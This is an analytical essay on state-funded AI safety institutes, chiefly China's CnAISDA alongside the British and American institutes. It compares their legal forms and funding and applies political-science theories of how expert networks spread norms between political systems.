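# Government-funded AI institutes and the spread of safety norms between political systems

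## What these institutes are and what it means to carry a norm

Many governments fund AI research institutes that operate between ministries, universities and companies. These institutes depend on public money but have their own legal identity or leadership. Eight Chinese institutions launched one of the newest, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired the event. He presented the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute (AISI), according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). An AISI is a government-backed body that studies AI risks or works to reduce them. Britain and the United States had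 announced the first two fifteen months earlier.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the fullest study of CnAISDA, argues that ideas about AI safety from abroad "can naturally diffuse across different political systems", and that the association is a case of this. Other China specialists doubt that the ideas arrive intact. The dispute is partly about what these institutes are and partly about what counts as an idea having arrived.

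Governments timed their joint work on AI safety around four summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In Seoul in May 2024, AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a group of governments that did not include China agreed to link their AISIs. The next summits were in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The hosts changed the key word in the summit's title from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi.

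### Why a state pays for a body at arm's length

A government that wants to understand AI can hire people into a ministry. Britain did so, and Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted dozens of researchers in the British institute, some of them among the best in the field. In many countries the knowledge stays in universities and laboratories, and the state pays for access to it. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as main conduits for policy ideas, and Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Pay is another reason to keep the expertise outside a ministry. A university or nonprofit has to compete with AI companies for staff but can often set salaries off the civil-service scale, although the British case shows that a ministry can sometimes recruit strong researchers too.

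Contact with foreigners matters more for the spread of ideas. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department convened the first meeting of an international network of AISIs in San Francisco. China had no AISI and was not a member, but individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports. Once CnAISDA existed, it could host meetings itself. In July 2026 it gathered more than 70 people for a closed-door evening in Shanghai to discuss testing frontier models. The guests included members of British, American and Indian delegations and science officials from foreign embassies, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

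Distance from a ministry does not always keep these channels open. In March 2025 the US government put one CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with a listed body or transferring technology to it. The list does not forbid conversation, but *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by Singer and others in AI Frontiers, predicts a chilling effect.

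Deniability is harder to document, because the arrangement works best when little is written down. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and the association's most visible advocate, wrote that it had "government support" but did not name a ministry. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and could not establish who had given that support. By the time of the AI Frontiers article, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed the backing. DigiChina reports observers' guess that the earlier delay came from officials' fear of announcing an AISI and then not being invited to join the network. Using a group of universities and laboratories lowers that risk, because excluding them would not quite be a snub to the state.

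The government also had a domestic reason to prefer a network, which spared it from choosing a single organisation. During 2024, several organisations in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be bidding to become the Chinese AISI, and some already had websites.

### Four institutional forms

An institute's form settles who hires its staff, who can close it and who answers for what it publishes.

A nonprofit laboratory or charity has its own board and accounts and can seek other funding if state money runs short. A government office lacks these protections. Its staff are public employees, and a minister can rename it or change its task. Araujo and colleagues place the original British, American and Japanese AISIs in this second category. All three are technical bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory power.

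In a network, existing bodies share a name but keep their own funders and managers. CnAISDA works this way and has no staff or budget of its own. Canada, France and India also built their AISIs around existing organisations. Finally, a government can pay a university or other nonprofit to run a centre for it, under a contract or grant that sets the task. Singapore's AISI comes closest to this because it is based at Nanyang Technological University, although Araujo and colleagues describe it as an existing government body with a new purpose.

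| Institute | What it is | Form |
|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Beijing laboratory for advanced AI, with a yearly conference that includes a safety forum | Nonprofit laboratory with backing from the city government |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Laboratory that builds AI models and tests them for risks | Government-backed laboratory |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute under the computer scientist Andrew Yao; co-organiser of the Paris launch | Research institute, member of CnAISDA |
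| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Institute under Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; acts as an AISI for the city | Research institute outside CnAISDA |
| CAICT | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which tests AI products and works on standards | Think tank inside the industry ministry |
| CnAISDA | Eight Chinese institutions under one name | Network |
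| Alan Turing Institute | Britain's national institute for data science and AI | Charity |
| UK AISI | AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 | Government office |
| CAISI | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 | Government office |
| Mila | Quebec's AI institute, in Montreal | Nonprofit |
| Singapore's AISI | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | University-run centre on government money |

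BAAI, the Alan Turing Institute and Mila are nonprofits. The UK AISI and CAISI are not, and neither is CAICT, which belongs to a ministry. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Zeng's institute in Beijing are harder to classify. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes both the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI as "government-backed", a term that doesn't specify their legal form.

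Nonprofit status is weak evidence of independence. DigiChina notes that every member of CnAISDA is subject to state supervision, whatever its form, and Singer and colleagues add that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally Communist Party officials. The forms are also easy for outsiders to confuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by experts from many countries, credits a researcher from the Alan Turing Institute, a charity, and a scientific adviser from Mila, a nonprofit, with the UK AISI, a government office, as its secretariat. Readers could not tell from the credits what kind of organization each one is.

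### What a safety norm is, and what it takes to carry one

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how people should build, test or limit AI. One example is that developers should test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, before releasing it. Another is that they should decide in advance what level of risk would make them hold a model back or add safeguards, as the companies that signed in Seoul promised to do.

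A carrier is a body that brings a norm from one setting into another and gets people there to consider it. Writers on the subject often call an institute a carrier for quite different achievements: repeating the norm's words, doing work that follows the norm, or getting others bound by it.

The wording of a norm is the easiest part to carry from one political system to another. The English version of the document that CnAISDA shared in Paris calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version, which Singer and colleagues print beside it, calls only for early warning of such systems. It leaves out the threshold, which is the part a developer could be held to. The translator may have added the word for style. Still, anyone who quoted the English text as proof that the norm from Seoul had reached China would be relying on a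 word that isn't in the Chinese version.

Shared technical work takes more effort than shared vocabulary and is harder to fake. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, together with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software that the UK AISI had written. This gives the AI Frontiers article an example of a shared tool as well as a shared vocabulary, though the article also describes the Chinese field as far less mature than the American one.

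Getting others to commit to a norm is a separate step. In December 2024, an industry alliance that CAICT helps to lead sponsored safety commitments that closely mirror those from Seoul. Seventeen Chinese companies signed them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Signing does not ensure compliance, however. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul text had fulfilled it. Compliance was also patchy elsewhere.

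Official standards are more binding, and people from the institutes sit on the committees that draft them. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the AI safety group of China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, and one of his vice-chairs comes from CAICT. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A chair can influence a draft but cannot stop the release of a model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks, and that CnAISDA is one interested party among many ministries and agencies.

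The word "carry" also implies that the norm came from somewhere else, which is not always true. In 2021, two years before Bletchley, China's science ministry published ethical norms for AI that called for it to remain under human control at all times. Xue Lan chaired the ministry's advisory body behind that text. When he speaks about human control in Paris, he may be repeating a foreign idea or a Chinese one that foreigners now share. Singer and colleagues allow for both possibilities, writing that Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s and that the summits gave those worries standing.

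### One word for safety and security

Even the word "safety" has no exact equivalent in Chinese, which uses *anquan* (安全) for both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, complains that this blurs a distinction engineers need. Roughly, safety is about harm that a system may do to its surroundings, as when a car's vision software misjudges a pedestrian. Security is about harm that something outside may do to the system, as when an intruder tampers with that software. Zhao's main example is the UK AISI. When the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, English readers saw a shift toward national security and crime, but ordinary Chinese uses *anquan* for both words.

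When Xi Jinping's government speaks of balancing development and *anquan*, as it has long done, the word also includes the security of the political order, and so control of information. Xi spoke of this balance again in Shanghai in July 2026, in the week that China founded an intergovernmental AI organisation there, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) translates the word as "security".

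A national standard for generative AI services, in force since 1 November 2025, shows how much the senses can overlap. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "safety" in the title because the translators judged that the drafters mostly had accidents and unforeseen problems in mind. The drafters' own English title uses "security". An appendix lists 31 risks, starting with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets come further down. Developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each political or discriminatory risk and 20 for each of the others. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks.

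The 31 risks include neither help with building a weapon nor loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. IAPS found "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons, in an early draft of the technical document on which the standard was based, but the first draft of the national standard no longer mentioned them. The final list omits frontier risks even though Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, all members of CnAISDA, were among the drafting organisations.

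China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats this as a reason to distrust talk of convergence. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 commitments also contributed to the standard. When those companies promise to red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find faults, the faults may include a frank answer about Taiwan. The researcher, Alex Colville, asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two offered only a statement about the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures.

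The objection holds against anyone who infers agreement from vocabulary, but it does not show that Chinese experts mean censorship whenever they say *anquan*. DigiChina considers the intended meaning at the summits to be clearly AI safety in the international sense. TC260, the committee responsible for the standard, has also issued a voluntary risk framework that covers chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. A single testing programme can include both senses. Jeffrey Ding, who translates CAICT's reports in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), often writes "safety/security", though he sometimes uses "safety" alone, including in the title. CAICT has tested whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, a concern familiar to Western laboratories. In a joint test with Ant Group, it also found "sensitive categories" in 6 per cent of the reasoning processes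 of DeepSeek's R1 model, and recorded that as a new type of content risk.

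## Theories of how experts spread norms between states

Political scientists developed most of the theory on this subject between 1992 and 2004, using cases such as the ozone layer, votes for women and nuclear arms control. They were not writing about AI, and they disagreed about what is decisive in spreading a norm. Some credit the experts who advise a government, some the structure of that government, and others the people who adapt a foreign idea to suit their own country.

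### How experts get a hearing

The best-known account comes from Haas (1992), whose *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization* argued that a government cannot work out its own interest on many technical problems without help. Its officials may want to protect the ozone layer without knowing what is thinning it, or who would gain and lose from a ban on the chemicals responsible. Haas called the people they turn to an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. The members may come from several disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim.

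Experts gain influence in steps. Officials seek advice when they are uncertain, often after a crisis has disrupted their usual routines. Sometimes the experts cause the shock themselves by publishing a finding that reaches the news. They then explain the problem's causes and effects and which options won't work, and officials use this to work out what their country's interests are. In the last step, which Haas called institutionalisation, members of the expert network gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, and their view of the problem outlasts the original alarm. When one network advises several governments, those governments may adopt compatible policies even if no powerful state has pressured them to.

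Politicians may also ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, to put off a decision or to have someone to blame later. Haas thought that experts called in for these reasons could still move policy towards goals the politicians had not intended. If so, an AI institute that a government founds for show may still change its policy in ways it did not intend.

Haas distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by how they respond when the evidence turns against them. He argued that experts who lost confidence in their causal explanation would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on and a bureaucracy would protect its mission and budget. The staff of an AI safety institute could fit more than one of these descriptions, since they have professional convictions about risk and work for an employer whose funding depends on others taking that risk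 seriously. They also agree on less than atmospheric chemists do. Singer and colleagues describe the evidence for catastrophic risks from AI as growing but inconclusive, and Haas observed that politics tends to settle the matter when evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions.

He also argued that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far any government follows its experts. One study in the same issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found expert agreement only in areas away from the main political fights. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complained that most research had focused on groups of scientists and single cases. That is a serious weakness for prediction, because single cases, many of them successes, are weak evidence of how often governments ignored expert advice.

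Haas wrote mainly about networks of people. In 2001 David Guston, an American scholar of science policy, wrote about the organisations where such people work. He described a boundary organisation as one that stands between science and politics and answers separately to each. It employs or involves people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate between them, and it produces things that both sides can use for their own purposes. For example, a researcher can treat the result of an AI model test as a measurement, and a minister can treat it as grounds for a decision. Such an organisation stays stable because it needs both audiences. If scientists stop trusting its results, the results lose their value to the minister too.

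Guston drew on American research policy and on environmental science, where the two lines of accountability lead to different people. That may not be true everywhere. In China, an institute that answers to a university and a ministry may be answering to the Communist Party through both.

### From a few states to many

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes the spread of a norm as a life cycle. It starts with "norm entrepreneurs", who may be experts, persuading governments one at a time. One example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and to promote the first Geneva Convention. Once enough governments have accepted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and spreads in a "cascade", as those governments press others to follow.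 In the final stage people stop arguing about the norm, though many norms never get that far.

Women's suffrage illustrates the tipping point in the spread of a norm. Twenty states adopted it between the Seneca Falls convention in 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from domestic movements. Some 48 more adopted it over the next twenty years, including countries with no such movement. Finnemore and Sikkink put the usual tipping point at about a third of all states, though they admitted that nobody had a good theory of why it falls there.

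The motive for adopting a norm therefore changes as the norm spreads. Early adopters have probably been persuaded, or pushed by their own citizens, while later ones may want to look legitimate, to belong, or to be well thought of. These later motives should be strongest in governments unsure of their standing abroad. Singer and colleagues count ten jurisdictions that had launched AISIs by the Paris summit, far short of a third of the world's states. Which states adopt the norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm would fail in its purpose without it. A ban on land mines, for example, would fail if the countries that make them stayed out. France and Britain, both producers, came to support the ban in mid-1997, shortly before the cascade. The United States and China are critical in this sense for a norm about testing the most capable AI models, and sixty other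 signatures would not make up for the loss of either.

Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and the organisation affects what they promote. Economists at the World Bank resisted norms about basic human needs, partly because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. By the same reasoning, an institute staffed by engineers who write tests would favour norms they can check with tests.

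Finnemore and Sikkink suggested looking for excuses as evidence of a norm that governments do not yet obey. When American officials explained why they had to keep using land mines in South Korea, they showed that they knew of the emerging norm against these weapons. Similarly, a developer that publishes its reasons for skipping a safety test acknowledges that it was expected to run the test, whereas a developer that stays silent does not.

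### Missile defence and the Pugwash meetings

People who hope that AI scientists can bring rival governments closer often have a Cold War precedent in mind. The Pugwash conferences, named after the Nova Scotia village where they began in 1957, brought together scientists from both blocs who did not formally speak for their governments. Such unofficial talks later became known as Track 2 dialogue. In the 1960s, a smaller group also met under the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

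At these meetings, the Americans argued that a defence against nuclear missiles could make both sides less safe, because the opponent would build more missiles to get through it. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann set out the case at a Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, in 1964. Soviet officials were slow to accept the argument, and Premier Alexei Kosygin was still arguing for missile defences when he met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. But in May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each of them to two defended sites.

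In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Adler argues that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the international understanding behind nuclear arms control. He describes this community as several factions that found common ground against intellectual and political rivals, which suggests that AI researchers could have influence despite their disagreements. He explains the spread of ideas as an evolutionary process in which politicians select some new ideas, and those they retain spread at home and then abroad. Matthew Evangelista examines the Soviet side more closely in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), arguing that contacts between scientists helped to change minds in Moscow.

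How much they helped is still in dispute. Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Their system around Moscow was expensive and of doubtful use, and by 1969 the United States had decided to deploy its own, so a treaty would spare them a race against a richer opponent. They had also heard the argument officially from the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who made it to Kosygin in person at Glassboro. A Soviet physicist could also reach the same conclusion independently. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, then working inside the secret weapons complex, wrote to the leadership in favour of accepting the American proposal for a mutual limit. All of these influences had time to act in the eight years between Udaipur and the treaty, so the order of events alone can't show how much each one mattered.

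The treaty's later history is better documented. In the 1980s, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield threatened it. American arms control experts defended it together with members of Congress and European allies, and it survived until President George W. Bush withdrew the United States in 2002.

### Why a closed state can adopt an idea quickly

The stronger example of state-funded institutes importing a foreign idea comes from Moscow in the 1980s. The idea was common security, which holds that in a nuclear stand-off neither side is safe unless the other feels safe too. Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat, introduced it to the Palme commission, a group of mostly elder statesmen under the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. The Soviet member was Georgii Arbatov, head of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Institute of the USA and Canada (ISKAN). The commission reported in 1982.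 In February 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev told a party congress that security between the superpowers could only be mutual.

In *Ideas do not float freely* (1994), Risse-Kappen traced this route and a second one through Pugwash. From 1984 a Pugwash working group discussed how to rebuild armies so that they could defend but not attack. Arbatov's deputy, Andrei Kokoshin, attended regularly and became a leading advocate of the idea at home. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced large troop cuts without asking for any in return.

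Risse-Kappen accepts that Gorbachev may have quoted Western politicians to justify what he already wanted, but points out that Gorbachev had shown no firm views on foreign policy before taking office and made real sacrifices to act on his new ones. The decline of the Soviet economy explains why he needed some change, but not why he chose this one, since he could have gained the same breathing space by returning to the arms control of the 1970s.

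The institutes and many of their foreign contacts existed before Gorbachev, but in Risse-Kappen's judgement they had almost no effect on Soviet foreign policy until he took power. (If that was also true in the early 1970s, Pugwash cannot have done much for the ABM Treaty, and the two accounts of scientific influence are hard to reconcile.) Risse-Kappen attributes the difference to the structure of the state. A foreign idea needs a channel into the political system, and then a coalition strong enough to carry it into policy. The Soviet Union had very few channels, and all of them led to the top leaders. Once those leaders had accepted an idea, however, its supporters hardly needed a coalition. Common security, for example, went from the Palme report to official policy in under four years.

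West Germany took about ten years to adopt the idea. The Social Democrats, the churches and the trade unions took it up first, and by the time the Christian Democrats adopted its language, it had support across the political centre. In the United States, almost anyone could reach policymakers, but few could keep a majority behind a proposal. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near both countries' nuclear test sites to show that inspectors could verify a test ban. The House of Representatives voted for a one-year moratorium, but the Reagan administration, Republicans in Congress and leading Democrats defeated it.

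An idea has more trouble entering a centralised state but has more influence once it is in. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) found that as the Soviet system loosened after 1989, advocates of disarmament had more freedom to promote their policies but less success in getting them carried out.

An institute close to a centralised state influences policy through its access to the leadership. It may look useless for years and then affect policy within months, because the leader has changed his mind or been replaced. Its gains are also easier to lose, since no party, union or voting public has adopted the idea and would defend it. Its staff have good reason to bring in ideas that the leadership is ready to hear, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell who persuaded whom. Risse-Kappen's theory has the same problem, because it explains Gorbachev's choice by his openness to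 the idea, and much of the evidence for that openness is the choice itself.

### What importers do to an idea

Common security also spread to Asia, in altered form. Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004) follows it to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), where diplomats and scholars discussed it as "cooperative security". Acharya objected to accounts that treat norms as lessons enlightened foreigners teach to backward locals. He proposed the term "localisation" for the process in which local people actively rework a foreign idea until it fits what they already believe and do.

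Amitav Acharya took the concept of norm localization from historians of early Southeast Asia. Rulers there sought out Indian ideas about authority because the ideas made them look more legitimate, not because a conqueror imposed them. They chose ideas that could be made to fit and pruned them, aiming to strengthen their existing kingship rather than replace it.

In the 1990s, ASEAN's governments faced two proposals from abroad. The first, cooperative security, met some resistance but led them to hold formal security talks among themselves and to put ASEAN at the centre of a new security body for the wider Asia-Pacific. The second, which drew on Western ideas about humanitarian intervention, would have let members involve themselves in each other's internal problems. Its supporters softened it to "flexible engagement", but it still conflicted with ASEAN's rule of non-interference and produced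 only a few weak instruments. Acharya argues that the outcomes differed because local people could rework the first idea to fit ASEAN's existing habits and make those habits more attractive, but could do much less with the second.

A good fit is easier to see after the event than before, which makes the theory less useful for forecasting. But Acharya measured success by changes in ASEAN's goals and its means of pursuing them, and a similar standard can be used for AI. Chinese experts who translate a safety norm into the language of *anquan* and economic development may be localising it or removing its substance. They have localised it if the reworked norm leads someone to run a new test or delay a release. A call for "early warning" that loses its threshold in Chinese has not yet met that standard.

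### Three explanations and how to test them

Singer and colleagues also claim that ideas like those behind CnAISDA can spread without formal international institutions. The history of women's suffrage makes this plausible. The first intergovernmental agency for women's issues, founded in 1928, covered only the Americas, yet suffrage spread in much the same way in other regions. But in their account, the Bletchley summit played a part in the Chinese case, so the process there was not entirely informal. Their claim is best treated as one of three competing hypotheses, since their paper contains evidence for all three.

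One theory is that the institutes spread norms between states, leading a government to do something it would not otherwise have done. Singer and colleagues cite a speech by Xi Jinping as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. A second theory is that a state sets up an institute because it needs one to join foreign talks, and the institute's beliefs are secondary. The same paper supports this theory when it concludes that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. A third theory is that engineers in Beijing and London devise similar precautions because they work with similar models and see similar failures, and would have done so even if they had never met. Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risk before the summits, which is at least compatible with this theory.

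The explanations lead to different expectations:

| What to look at | If institutes carry norms | If they are an entry ticket | If the technology explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | People with foreign contacts change first, and their government follows | Activity rises before summits and falls after them | Groups with and without foreign contacts change together, after the same technical event |
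| Wording | Foreign concepts appear in domestic documents, with their details | Foreign concepts appear mainly in texts for foreigners | Similar practices appear under unrelated names |
| Cost to the adopter | The adopter accepts delay, expense or a limit on its freedom | The adopter pays for travel and events and little else | The adopter pays for precautions that protect its own products |
| Change of government | Trained staff and routines keep the norm alive | The work lapses once the seat loses its value | The work continues while the hazard does |

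Different evidence would seriously weaken each explanation. The entry-ticket explanation would be weaker if a state spent money on safety tests at home without advertising it abroad. The carrier explanation would be weaker if laboratories with no link to the institutes had adopted the same practices just as early. The best evidence against the technological explanation is a copied accident, such as an arbitrary cut-off or an odd category that appears in two countries' safety rules. Two teams can easily discover the same danger independently, but they are unlikely to choose the same odd number as a cut-off. Scholars of old manuscripts use similar reasoning when they show that one scribe copied another by finding the same mistakes in both texts.

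The explanations can also apply one after another. A government may found an institute to gain a place in international discussions, then find that its staff have acquired convictions there, as Haas would expect. The explanations can also apply at the same time. While ISKAN's staff were adopting the idea of common security from West Europeans, analysts at another Moscow institute, IMEMO, were persuading Gorbachev to see the world as interdependent. Risse-Kappen found little evidence that foreign contacts had mattered to the IMEMO analysts.

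Some of the tests are easier to apply in some countries than in others. Britain and the United States have both elected new governments, so a researcher can see what each did with the institute it inherited. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, so a researcher studying China has to look for a change in official priorities, or the fall of a patron, and ask whether the safety work outlasted it. Timing is hard to test in any country. Haas and his colleagues compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. A similar comparison for AI would need developers whom the international discussion of safety has never reached, and there may be none, because the field publishes so much of its work online.

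## What charters and budgets show about state control

A government that funds an AI institute has five main ways to control it. It chooses the institute's legal form. It may appoint the director or some of the board. It provides core funding, which pays for running costs rather than single projects. It writes the mandate or must approve it. It may also be able to close the institute, or let it lapse by not renewing an agreement.

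Core funding usually matters more than its share of the budget suggests. An institute that loses a project grant can drop the project, but one that loses its core funding has to dismiss the staff who apply for grants. A funder can also use one power in place of another. A minister with no legal say over who runs a charity can still make next year's funding conditional on a change of leadership.

Much of this interference is recorded in charity registers, spending bills and official announcements that anyone can check. Britain and the United States publish far more of these records than China does, so a comparison of documents will tend to find more interference in those two countries, which hide it less.

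### The first AISIs in 2024

Comparisons of these bodies began to appear in 2024. That October, Araujo and colleagues studied seven jurisdictions, relying largely on government announcements and other people's analyses. They identified the British, American and Japanese AISIs as a "first wave" with the same basic design, and compared them with looser equivalents in the European Union, Canada, France and Singapore. The first-wave bodies researched AI safety, helped to develop technical standards, and brought governments and companies together. All of this work centred on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

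Critics already thought the new institutes were too narrow. Some wanted more attention to fairness and bias, others to innovation and national competitiveness. They also asked why governments needed a new body to do what standards organisations already did, and whether an institute that depended on companies' cooperation could judge those companies' models impartially.

The budget figures are the weakest part of the study. All but Canada's came from one article by Alex Petropoulos of the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The entries for Japan and France were "unclear". Britain had £100 million to last until 2030, and the United States had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

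Araujo and colleagues were better at predicting what would come next, expecting that a second wave of institutes might focus more on innovation and appeal to developing countries. France and India announced their AISIs in January 2025, and Singer and colleagues found that neither government mentioned the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. The 2024 study gave little weight to China, where Zeng Yi's Chinese AI Safety Network had weak links to the government. Four months after the study, a different Chinese network, CnAISDA, appeared in Paris with official backing.

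### Legal form

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, IAPS, 2024) is the fullest survey of the Chinese side. Elmgren and Guest reviewed English-language reporting on Chinese AI policy and searched in Mandarin, both generally and on Chinese government websites, for terms such as "AI safety" with "testing" or "standards". They included institutions that had close links to the state and did at least one of the three jobs of a first-wave AISI. They recommended five as partners for foreign AISIs: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, the standards committee TC260, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Three of the five joined CnAISDA, and a fourth belongs to a university that did.

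The survey included only organizations with state links, so it can't show how common independent safety work is in China. It also shares an author, Oliver Guest, with the first-wave study and the CnAISDA paper, so agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than agreement among studies with no shared author.

BAAI's legal label is the most misleading about where its money comes from. It is a "private non-enterprise unit" (*minban feiqiye danwei*), a category that also includes private schools and clinics. National regulations from 1998 reserve this form for nonprofit services run with non-state assets. An applicant needs approval from both a supervising state body and the civil affairs office that keeps the register. Peking University, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched BAAI in November 2018 with five companies: Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Meituan and Megvii. Yet Elmgren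 and Guest list BAAI among the institutions funded wholly or mainly by the state, and they name the Beijing city government and the national science ministry as its funders.

Beijing also counts BAAI as a "new-type" research institution, a category the city created in 2018. The city gives these institutions steady funding and more freedom to hire and spend than ordinary state institutes have, then reviews their results. They have real autonomy, but mostly over how they do their work.

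The Shanghai AI Laboratory's status is less clear. The city announced it in 2020 at its annual World AI Conference, where Mayor Gong Zheng unveiled the nameplate. Elmgren and Guest confirm that Shanghai funds it and think the national government may too, since some unofficial sources describe it as a national laboratory. Its stated purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce original technology, but it also works on safety.

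The Communist Party can establish branches in nonprofits however they are registered. Its constitution requires a branch in any workplace with at least three Party members, including companies and social organisations. In 2018 the Ministry of Civil Affairs told social organisations to write Party-building into their charters. Such a clause shows that the Party has a formal place in the organisation, but not whether the branch discusses the research programme or mostly organises study sessions.

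CnAISDA is the hardest of the Chinese bodies to trace in documents. Its members are BAAI, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Tsinghua, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). They answer to at least five superiors. CAICT and CCID belong to the industry ministry, the two universities come under the education ministry, the Institute of Automation is part of the Academy, and the two big laboratories, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, depend on rival cities. None of these funders could redirect the association by cutting a budget. The association also has no visible means of compelling its members to act.

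Unlike the others, CCID had little record in AI policy. It provides research and support services to the ministry and to industry bodies, including the national semiconductor association, and has a side business in military technology. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to handle administration, or to represent industrial development among many people worried about safety.

In February 2025, DigiChina found that the association's website was only in English and had many broken links. The site listed ten experts without their roles and named no director. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found a telephone number and an address, both at Tsinghua, but no formal secretariat. They saw few signs that the association would test models or do other domestic work of its own.

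Britain funds AI work through both a charity and a government office. Five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, set up the charity, the Alan Turing Institute, in 2015. Its trustees must by law pursue the charity's purposes, even when a minister would prefer others. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no trustees, and its staff work for the minister.

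CAISI is also a government office, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents from 2026 still use the older name.

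The United States has no nonprofit AISI. Its nearest equivalent is the federally funded research and development centre, which a nonprofit or university runs for a government agency under a long contract. RAND, a research institute in California, runs several for defence and security agencies. MITRE, a nonprofit engineering company, runs others, including a cybersecurity centre sponsored by NIST. Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute for the Defense Department. Federal procurement rules require the operator to be objective and free of conflicts of interest, and in return it gets access to government information that ordinary contractors don't. The sponsor must review the agreement at least every five years. It can't hire or fire the researchers, but it approves their tasks and can eventually end the agreement. RAND also takes philanthropic money for some of its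 work on AI risk, so those researchers have a second funder to satisfy.

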